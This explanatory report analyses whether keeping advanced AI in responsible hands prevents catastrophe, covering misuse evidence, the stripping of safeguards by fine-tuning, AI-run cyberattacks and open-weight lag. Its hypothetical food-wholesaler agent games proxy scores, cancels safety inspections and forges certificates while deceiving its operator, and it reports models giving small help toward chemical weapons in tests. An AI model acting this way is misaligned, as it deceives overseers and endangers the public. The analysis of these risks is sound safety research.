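# Human misuse of advanced AI, and why preventing it does not solve the alignment problem

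## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

Misuse of artificial intelligence means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. The misuser may be a fraudster with an ordinary chatbot account, a company, a government, or a thief with a stolen copy of the system. Anyone who decides what the system should do is its *operator*. Concern about misuse has grown as AI systems have become more capable, since a system that writes software or plans laboratory work for an honest customer could do the same for a dishonest one. One obviously appealing response is to keep the most capable systems in responsible hands.

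The reasoning behind the claim is roughly as follows. An AI system is a tool with no ambitions of its own. It does what its operators want, so if it contributes to a disaster, some operator wanted the disaster or didn't care. Societies have long practice in keeping dangerous things, such as explosives and pathogens, away from dangerous people. A few careful developers should therefore hold the most capable systems, vet their customers and serve only those who pass. This would prevent the disasters while still allowing AI to bring medicines and economic growth.

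The investor Marc Andreessen states the diagnosis bluntly. On the website of his firm, a16z, he describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people" and says that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He goes through five commonly proposed risks and accepts only one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. The passage appears in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). The essay *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* makes the same diagnosis about human survival. Its author worries more about "humans deliberately using power stupidly, selfishly or both" than about well-meaning researchers who ask for something good and get something bad.

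Agreeing with the diagnosis doesn't commit anyone to the remedy. Andreessen calls the proliferation of AI, meaning its spread from the first holders to others, a moral obligation. The *High-Order Bit* essay describes each new capability as passing rapidly from one research group to everybody else, which, if true, makes restriction hard to keep up. So the plan to keep AI in responsible hands needs more than the thought that people are the problem. It needs four premises:

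1. Bad operators could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI.
2. Somebody can keep the capability away from them.
3. The people who keep the capability will use it well.
4. The system will do what those people mean.

The first premise gives the reason to act, so if it is false, the plan is unnecessary. The plan works only if the other three premises are all true. Even someone who gives each of those three a 90 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the plan only about a 73 percent chance of working. The three also require different kinds of evidence (about security and economics, about institutions, and about why AI systems behave as they do), so the sections below test the premises one at a time, in order.

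The fourth premise concerns the alignment problem, which is the problem of building systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. This premise is the easiest to overlook, because "it does what its operators want" can sound like part of the meaning of "tool". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi reconstructs the view of people who overlook it. They see no need to picture AIs as independent agents in the economy, and they think the job is to make the tools work as intended, guard against misuse and prepare society as for any other technology. He thinks this view is fine for now but "Obvious Nonsense" in the long term, because a person operating a sufficiently capable AI may not have the option of leaving it as a mere tool. Whether he is right depends on how developers make these systems.

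### How developers train a model, and why a copy is enough

A present-day model is a very large mathematical function, and its *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside it, hundreds of billions of them or more in the largest models. The weights start out random, and the output is gibberish. The developer feeds in text with the continuation hidden, the model predicts what comes next, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on an enormous body of text, the model can write, translate and program. In a second stage, the model answers questions and attempts tasks, people or other programs score the results, and the weights move toward whatever scored well. Most of the way a model responds, including its habit of refusing harmful requests, comes from this stage. No engineer types in the goals the model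 is to pursue at any point. An article at HSToday makes the general point that machine-learning systems develop their own strategies for completing objectives, and that the objectives themselves may be mis-specified or learned incorrectly. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they find out what they have produced largely by testing it.

The finished product is a file of numbers, called weights, plus a fairly short program that runs them. This is why so much of the debate about misuse is about who holds the file. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips running for weeks or months, but copying it takes only as long as moving a large file. The copy can do everything the original can. Running it still takes serious hardware, though far less than training it did. The new owner also escapes the developer's customer checks and monitoring, which run on the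 developer's own servers. The copy does keep the model's trained refusals, since they are in the weights, but these are easy to remove. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of researchers at Google DeepMind, note that whoever has the weights can often remove safeguards simply by fine-tuning, which means a little further training. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* accordingly says that a decision to share weights must allow for what a malicious party could turn the model into. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. The result is usually called an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot recall it after release.

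### Sorting harms by who intended them

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most discussion had settled on two kinds of risk. Misuse risk was the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases were malicious, such as faking video to disrupt politics or using drones as mobile bombs. Accident risk was the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. They objected that both categories describe only the last step before the harm.

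They illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit. Better engineers might have helped. Different incentives would have helped too, but improving the vision system would not have changed the incentives.

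Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term *structural risk* for danger that comes from the situation people act in, so it would stay about as high if any one of them behaved differently. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. On one reading, which historians dispute, the railways helped cause a war even though nobody misused them and the trains ran as designed.

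This narrows the claim. In a case like the railways, all four premises can be true and disaster can still happen. The premises could at most rule out disasters that an operator intends or that a system causes against its operator's wishes, not those that happen because responsible developers push one another to rush.

Shah and colleagues sort risks similarly, by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person takes different measures from defending against a hostile system. In *misuse*, the user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing it. *Structural risks* come from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems, with no single one at fault.

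"Knowingly" has a technical sense here and doesn't require malice. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it lies inside the model or its training process, even if the model couldn't state that reason. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a model that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so. The joke is a mistake because the fact that made it hurtful lay outside the system.

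Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident" for both misalignment and mistakes, which is too broad for judging a plan that may address one but not the other. In this report, *accident* therefore means what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, and *misalignment* means a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or operators want it to pursue.

The other point concerns misuse, which Shah and colleagues define against the wishes of the developer. Read literally, a developer that turned its own system on the public would not be misusing it. That is a sensible definition for a company working out how to protect its product, but it would make the third premise true by vocabulary. Others draw the line more widely. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count corporations and nation states among the possible misusers and point out that in misuse the system may work exactly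 as designed. OpenAI's list of misuses includes censorship and surveillance, which are mostly things that the authorities do. Misuse in the wider sense can come from any operator, the developer included. (Some harms fit none of the boxes neatly: a commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence somewhere between accident and misuse.)

### One instruction, three ways to go wrong

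Suppose a food wholesaler asks an AI agent to cut the firm's costs by a tenth. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. This one has access to the firm's email, contracts and payments. The firm pays an outside company to inspect its cold stores. Some weeks later the inspections have stopped, a cold store has failed, and spoiled food has reached the shops.

In the misuse version, the finance director wanted to stop the inspections and didn't care who fell ill. He told the agent to cancel the contract and fake the certificates, and it did.

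In the misalignment version the director is honest. She wants lower costs and safe food, and she said both. But during training the agent earned high scores for savings and for paperwork that reviewers passed, and the reviewers seldom checked whether the paperwork was true. The agent now pursues those things. It cancels the inspections and produces the certificates itself. It doesn't lack information about the director's wishes: if she had asked it beforehand whether a wholesaler would want forged safety certificates, it would have answered correctly that she would not. (The scores were a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the developer was really after.)

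In the accident version, the director is also honest, and the agent is working toward what she wants. The inspection company changed its name last year, so its contract appears in the records twice. The agent mistakes this for a double payment and cancels the active entry. The office staff could have warned it, but none of them had written the change down. Shah and colleagues describe the same hazard in hospitals, where staff pass on important facts by word of mouth and a system with access only to the digital record will miss them.

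The three cases look alike to the shops, but they differ in what would have prevented them. An honest director would have prevented the misuse. In the misalignment case the director is already honest, so the AI is in responsible hands, and the food spoils anyway. Ordinary precautions, such as requiring a human to confirm every cancellation of a safety contract, would probably have caught the accident. Shah and colleagues think that standard safety engineering of this sort makes severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan. One exception they allow is military use, because competition may push AI into settings where a single error could do great harm.

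The talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* makes a reasonable objection to separating misuse from misalignment at all. It argues that once AIs are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to go off and do something by itself, and from then on its behavior may look the same as that of an agent that does harm without being told to. Only the first step differs, and perhaps people shouldn't organize their thinking about threats around it. This seems right for someone designing a defense against a rogue agent, since the forged certificates do the same damage whoever wanted them. But a plan to keep AI in responsible hands can change only that first step, so judging the plan requires knowing how much of the danger begins there.

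### Aligned with whom?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that by "aligned" he means *intent alignment*, which a system has if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In this narrow technical sense, "aligned" does not mean "good", though readers may take it that way. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) starts from much the same definition and traces it to a 2018 article by Christiano.

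The word "trying" separates what a system aims at from how well it does. The agent that misread the records was intent-aligned but badly informed, and better records would have made it more useful without making it more aligned. The agent that forged certificates for the crooked director was also intent-aligned. Only the agent that deceived an honest director fails the test. So intent alignment is the core of what the fourth premise requires, but it does nothing for the third. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make the same point about an aligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity, which would work toward bad outcomes if the people it served had malicious or merely thoughtless goals. They separate the technical question of how to align a system from the ethical question of which goals to align it with.

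Even the narrow definition leaves open whose goals count. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung speak of what a system's "designers/users" want, but designers and users may disagree. Suppose the developer has trained the wholesaler's agent never to forge a safety document, and the agent refuses the crooked director's order to forge one. The agent is aligned with its developer but not with the director, who is paying for it. The person or group whose goals a system should serve is its *alignment target*, and here the candidates include the director, the firm's owners, the developer, the food regulator and the people who eat the food. OpenAI defines misalignment as behavior out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". These four standards can conflict, as they did when the first agent followed the director's instructions and violated most people's values.

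Andreessen raises the same question, "Whose human values?", as a reason to distrust the people who work on alignment. The question is fair, and it applies equally to the plan to keep AI in responsible hands, because restricting access to a few developers still leaves them to choose the target.

Choosing a good target isn't enough either. When the honest director said "cut costs by a tenth", she left several conditions unstated: obey the law, keep the suppliers the firm will need next year, and don't dismiss the night shift by email. A human manager would fill in most of these without noticing. *Goal specification* is the task of expressing what someone wants in a form that developers can train a system on or operators can tell it to pursue, and good character doesn't make an operator better at it.

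## Which kinds of misuse could become catastrophic

The plan's first premise was that bad operators could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. Most misuse is far less harmful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on a network of dating apps that promised real humans. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. This is cruel, but police and app stores can deal with it, and stopping it would not justify confining the most capable AI to a handful of developers.

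The plan would shut out outsiders, meaning people who neither build the most capable systems nor control them. So the premise depends on whether outsiders could do something much worse. (If developers or officials used their own system to seize power, that would be a catastrophe too, but keeping outsiders away wouldn't prevent it.)

Whether an attack counts as catastrophic depends on where one sets the threshold. In October 2001, letters containing anthrax were mailed to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet, according to the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), so even a small attack can have large political effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a very high threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defines "civilizational devastation" as the death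 of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a halving of the world economy that lasts more than a decade. An attack that killed ten million people would fall far short of this, but preventing it would still be very important.

### A few willing people among billions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

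In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult and expensive to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. The secret would have come out eventually, and nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed city after city.

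The argument rests on the variety of human motives. Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a shorter version of the argument in Aeon, states that for any immoral or self-defeating action, some fraction of humanity will choose it. If that fraction is one in a million, it amounts to about 8,000 people. Such people have not destroyed civilization so far because it is hard to do. A technology that made it easy would remove that protection, even if nobody became more malicious.

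Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The easier a weapon is to build, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilization. A weapon that almost anyone could build in an afternoon would be a threat even if each one destroyed only a city, and so would a weapon that very few people could build if it could kill a billion people.

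### An illustrative calculation

We can roughly estimate the rate of catastrophes by multiplying the number of people willing to attempt one, the share of them who try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people are willing, 1 percent of them try each year, and each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. That makes ten attempts a year and, on average, one catastrophe a century. If AI raises the chance of success to 1 percent, the average rises to one catastrophe a decade, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years rises from about 10 percent to about 63 percent.

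AI mostly changes the chance of success. *Uplift* is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than with the other means at hand, and the example assumes a tenfold uplift. AI could also raise the share of willing people who try, since people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. Its effects on how many people want to kill millions of strangers are less obvious.

The chance of success is also the least known of the three numbers. Investigators can count known plots to estimate roughly how many people are willing and how many try. But nobody has ever succeeded at this scale, and a record of no successes fits many probabilities. If history contained 100 serious attempts that all failed, the true chance of success could be 0.1 percent, or as high as about 3 percent, without making the record surprising. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes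 a deeper difficulty, which is that many possible disasters have never happened or even occurred to analysts, who therefore can't assign them a probability. It adds that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which would bias the estimates downward.

In a reply to Bostrom also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that people keep warning that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but says he has yet to see data showing such a trend for any of them. He also cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law, and worries that extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Both points seem right as far as they go. A missing trend is good evidence against a slow build-up of danger, but much weaker evidence about a sudden change in what people can do. In Bostrom's example, the data would have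 shown no trend until someone published the recipe. So it matters a lot whether anyone can measure uplift directly, before an attack.

### Biology: what a laboratory trial found

Biology is the usual candidate for a weapon about as destructive as a nuclear bomb but much easier to make, because a contagious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. A chemical weapon or a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person either, which is partly why the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and not thousands. AI models have scored better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those scores don't show that anybody with a chatbot now has an expert's abilities.

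Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus that isn't known to cause disease. The researchers told them the goals but not how to reach them or which materials to use. The chatbots ran without the separate filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

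The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, although the chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest of these four gaps was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with chatbots and 55.3 percent without.

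The main result alone does not rule out a substantial benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the chatbot group to finish, but far fewer did. They calculated that a trial with completion rates this low had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less trust. They estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62.

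With these ratios, the illustrative calculation gives about one catastrophe every 70 years instead of every 100, with a range of 38 to 135 years. That is much less frightening than one a decade. But the ratios describe single laboratory tasks, and a real project would involve many. Over five independent stages, a ratio of 1.4 at each would multiply to more than 5, while the lower figure of 0.74 would multiply to less than a quarter. The stages surely aren't independent, since a careful person will tend to do well at all of them, so neither number is a forecast, but they show how a fairly modest uncertainty about one task can become a huge uncertainty about a project.

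Participants with chatbots started tasks more often and got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, presumably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to read about it. Chatbot users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the chatbots had helped them, and the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest. In the DNA task, the chatbots often gave wrong answers, which a novice would have trouble noticing.

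### Why mid-2025 models limit what the trial shows

The participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Developers have since replaced all of them, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Some of the failures in 2025 came from wrong answers, which later models may well give less often, and some came from poor manual technique, which better written advice does less to fix. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested only novices, so the trial doesn't show what the same models could do for a trained biologist, who is better placed to spot the mistakes.

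The best available evidence on trained users comes from developers' statements about their own models, and Anthropic's position has shifted. In its tests, 2025 models, including the Opus 4 that some of Hong's participants used, were well below the threshold for meaningfully assisting a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. As of 2026, Anthropic calls the evidence for its current models "no longer certain" and says it can't give the same assurance, which is a weaker claim than saying that the models do help such a user. As a precaution, it released Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on biology questions.

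Misuse also depends on whether a model will comply with a harmful request. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had, in some tests, knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". Anthropic called the risk in that assessment low but not negligible, but the assessment mostly concerned what models might do without a malicious operator, so this rating is not an estimate of the risk of chemical terrorism. Small help may add nothing to what a chemist already knows, but the tests did show that the models' trained refusals have gaps.

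Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that worried the company. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic explicitly does not claim they meant harm. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help detect a pandemic early or help start one. Filters on the stronger models had restricted the researcher to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited, mostly clerical help with data and study design. In another, the much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. A review of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

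The people in these cases already had training, laboratories and state backing, which doesn't fit the picture of a lone amateur with a chatbot. A model helps such people work faster, and the uplift that Hong and colleagues measured in undergraduates doesn't show whether theirs would be large or small. Anthropic doesn't take the cases as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

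### Cyberattacks: more evidence, smaller disasters

Computer crime requires no manual skill, and much of the work is writing and running software, which current models do best. The evidence of uplift is much stronger here.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated attack range in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The length matters because errors compound. If a model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and can't recover from an error, it will complete the whole attack in about 3 percent of its attempts. At 98 percent per step, it will complete about half. Real agents can often retry, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a model may seem harmless for a long time and then become able to complete the attack after a modest gain in reliability. In this way, AI could multiply the chance of success by ten or more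 without anybody inventing a new kind of attack.

Real attackers have quickly adopted the technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Anthropic's coding tool, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group had Claude carry out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, this practice had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

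The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organizations. Its automated search found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month. A single French-speaking activist attacked political parties and media in Europe and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another case, criminals collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

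Anthropic defines uplift in this report as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what the same actor would have done without AI. Hong and colleagues had a comparison group of 76 people with no chatbot. Anthropic has no such group of hackers, so its uplift figures rest on expert judgment. That judgment seems fairly safe for the undergraduates and the lone activist, since campaigns on that scale used to take teams. It is harder to make for the Russian espionage operators in the same report, who were presumably already good at their work. Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and it can describe only the attackers it caught.

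The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have tighter safeguards, apart from one case of distillation, in which an outside laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. The tighter safeguards seem to be holding, but this also means the intrusions in the report don't show what a malicious operator could do with the strongest models.

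All these cases involved theft, spying or extortion, and Anthropic reports no deaths. To become a catastrophe of even the ten-million kind, a cyberattack would have to disable things people need to stay alive, such as power, water or hospitals, across a large area and for a long time. The closest case in the report is a group of criminals who claimed they could remotely control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Engineers can usually restore computer systems from backups, but there is no comparable remedy for an epidemic. The measured help AI has given attackers is therefore far greater for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, but the worst biological attack would do more harm than the worst cyberattack.

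Conventional weapons fall in between. The same report describes six cases of people using Claude to work on such weapons or on the intelligence and procurement behind them. A group in Yemen used it in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, test-fired the rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, partly because one major AI-enabled terrorist attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation. That is a good reason to hire experts on bombs, but each bomb does only local damage, so conventional terrorism supports the premise only if the political reaction counts as part of the catastrophe.

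### What the skeptics say

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will produce mass-casualty terrorism. Laboratory skill comes from practice, and the trial supports this, since around 95 percent of the chatbot users failed. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. An attacker would have to obtain all of this without attracting attention, and no chatbot can supply it.

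The skeptics also doubt that terrorists want such weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically favored technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before criminals do, and scientists can use it to develop vaccines.

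The point about terrorists' preferences concerns how many people are willing to cause a catastrophe and how many try, and it may well be correct. If only 100 people in the world are willing rather than 1,000, the illustrative rate drops to one catastrophe per thousand years, but a tenfold uplift would bring it back to one per century. The risk comes from the people who don't share the usual preference for guns and trucks. The behavior of most terrorists is good evidence that there are few such people, but poor evidence about what those few would do.

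The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it. But the DNA and virus tasks were much harder than the experts had predicted. So experts, including the skeptics, aren't very reliable judges of which skills are hard to learn. The need for skill is also a weaker barrier for people who already have it, like the scientists in Anthropic's cases.

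The point about materials seems to me the strongest of the skeptics' arguments, and it has a practical consequence.

Governments can restrict access to the materials even if access to AI is unrestricted. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. Such measures would protect against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any, but do little about a state program that has its own laboratories.

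Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers probably depends on how fast a defense can reach everyone. A software company can send out a repair within days, although many customers will be slow to install it. Anthropic reports that when a security product detected one of the Russian operators' tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until it went undetected, so the defenders' work gave them less time than it used to. In biology the delay is much longer. Even if AI designed a vaccine in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spread.

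Outsiders also include governments that obtain another country's system. Such a government needs neither a chatbot's laboratory advice nor a suicidal motive to cause a catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* notes that war has historically been a major way that new technologies cause destruction. It considers whether AI could design weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, and whether automation could undermine nuclear deterrence and lead to unintended escalation. The illustrative calculation doesn't cover war, which involves a few strong, capable actors rather than the many weak ones it assumes will nearly always fail.

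The premise is only that outsiders could cause a catastrophe, and none of this proves that they will. The possibility is hard to dismiss for biology and war, even though the one randomized trial found little uplift. AI clearly helps people carry out cyberattacks, but the idea that those attacks could become catastrophic is still speculative.

Future events may settle some of the disagreement. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues investigate a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack before it happens. They ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to it, describe two hypothetical attacks, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur. Because distributors and governments can also make mistakes, a developer could do everything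 right and its technology, or a rival's, could still be used in the attack.

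## How long a dangerous capability stays in few hands

The plan's second premise was that somebody can keep a dangerous capability away from bad operators. Even a temporary barrier could be useful, so it matters how long the capability takes to spread. It can spread if a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, or if an outsider steals the weights, develops such a model independently, or trains one on the first model's answers (distillation). These routes differ enormously in speed, and the fastest determines how long the capability stays with its first holders.

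### Open release

The spread of a capability is easiest to time when it happens through open release. Researchers give the same tests to open-weight models and to closed models, which run only on servers that their developers control. They count the months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open one to match it. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into one index. The best open models of early 2026 trailed the best closed ones on that index by an average of four months. The difference in scores was 8 points, about as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5.

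In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyberattack skills, the only skills it measured. The estimate rests mainly on tests of GLM-5.2, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has few tests of that length. But a real attacker needs a model that can carry out many steps, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

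AISI had measured the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it seemed to be shrinking. Later measurements don't clearly continue that trend. In the table below, the July figure is AISI's, and the others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

| Published | What the tests covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
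| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

The kind of test seems to matter at least as much as the date. The general figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the four-month gap in general ability is really nearly eight months.

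AISI warns that its figure of 4 to 7 months covers only cyber skills and supports no inference about other capabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a biological capability would spread. AISI also says the figure doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The evidence since then is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American evaluation in which Kimi K3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, to have crossed the threshold that Mythos set. Z.ai had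 released it by September, which would make the lag about five months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, and therefore somewhat below Mythos.

The speed of this route depends on a developer close behind the leaders being willing to publish its models' weights, and that willingness could change. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the spring of 2026, as available only through a service. If the few companies that now make the best open models all withheld their weights in this way, the lag would grow even if the technology stayed the same.

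Once a model's weights are public, the capability tends to get cheaper. AISI estimated that one full run at the 32-step attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the older Claude models. In November 2026 the testing company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on WIRED. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder of the two scenarios, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

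### Independent development

An outsider that gets no help from the first holder needs chips, skilled people and money. How soon it can afford to catch up depends mostly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency grows roughly 3 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that it grows about 4 times a year.

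The range of estimates matters because the gains compound. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on the training run that first produces some capability. If efficiency triples every year, the same result costs about $11 million two years later. If efficiency grows 1.8 times a year, it costs about $31 million, and if it grows 5.3 times a year, it costs less than $4 million. A large criminal organization might manage $4 million, but far fewer could find $31 million. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, which raise the real cost of catching up, while cheaper chips lower it.

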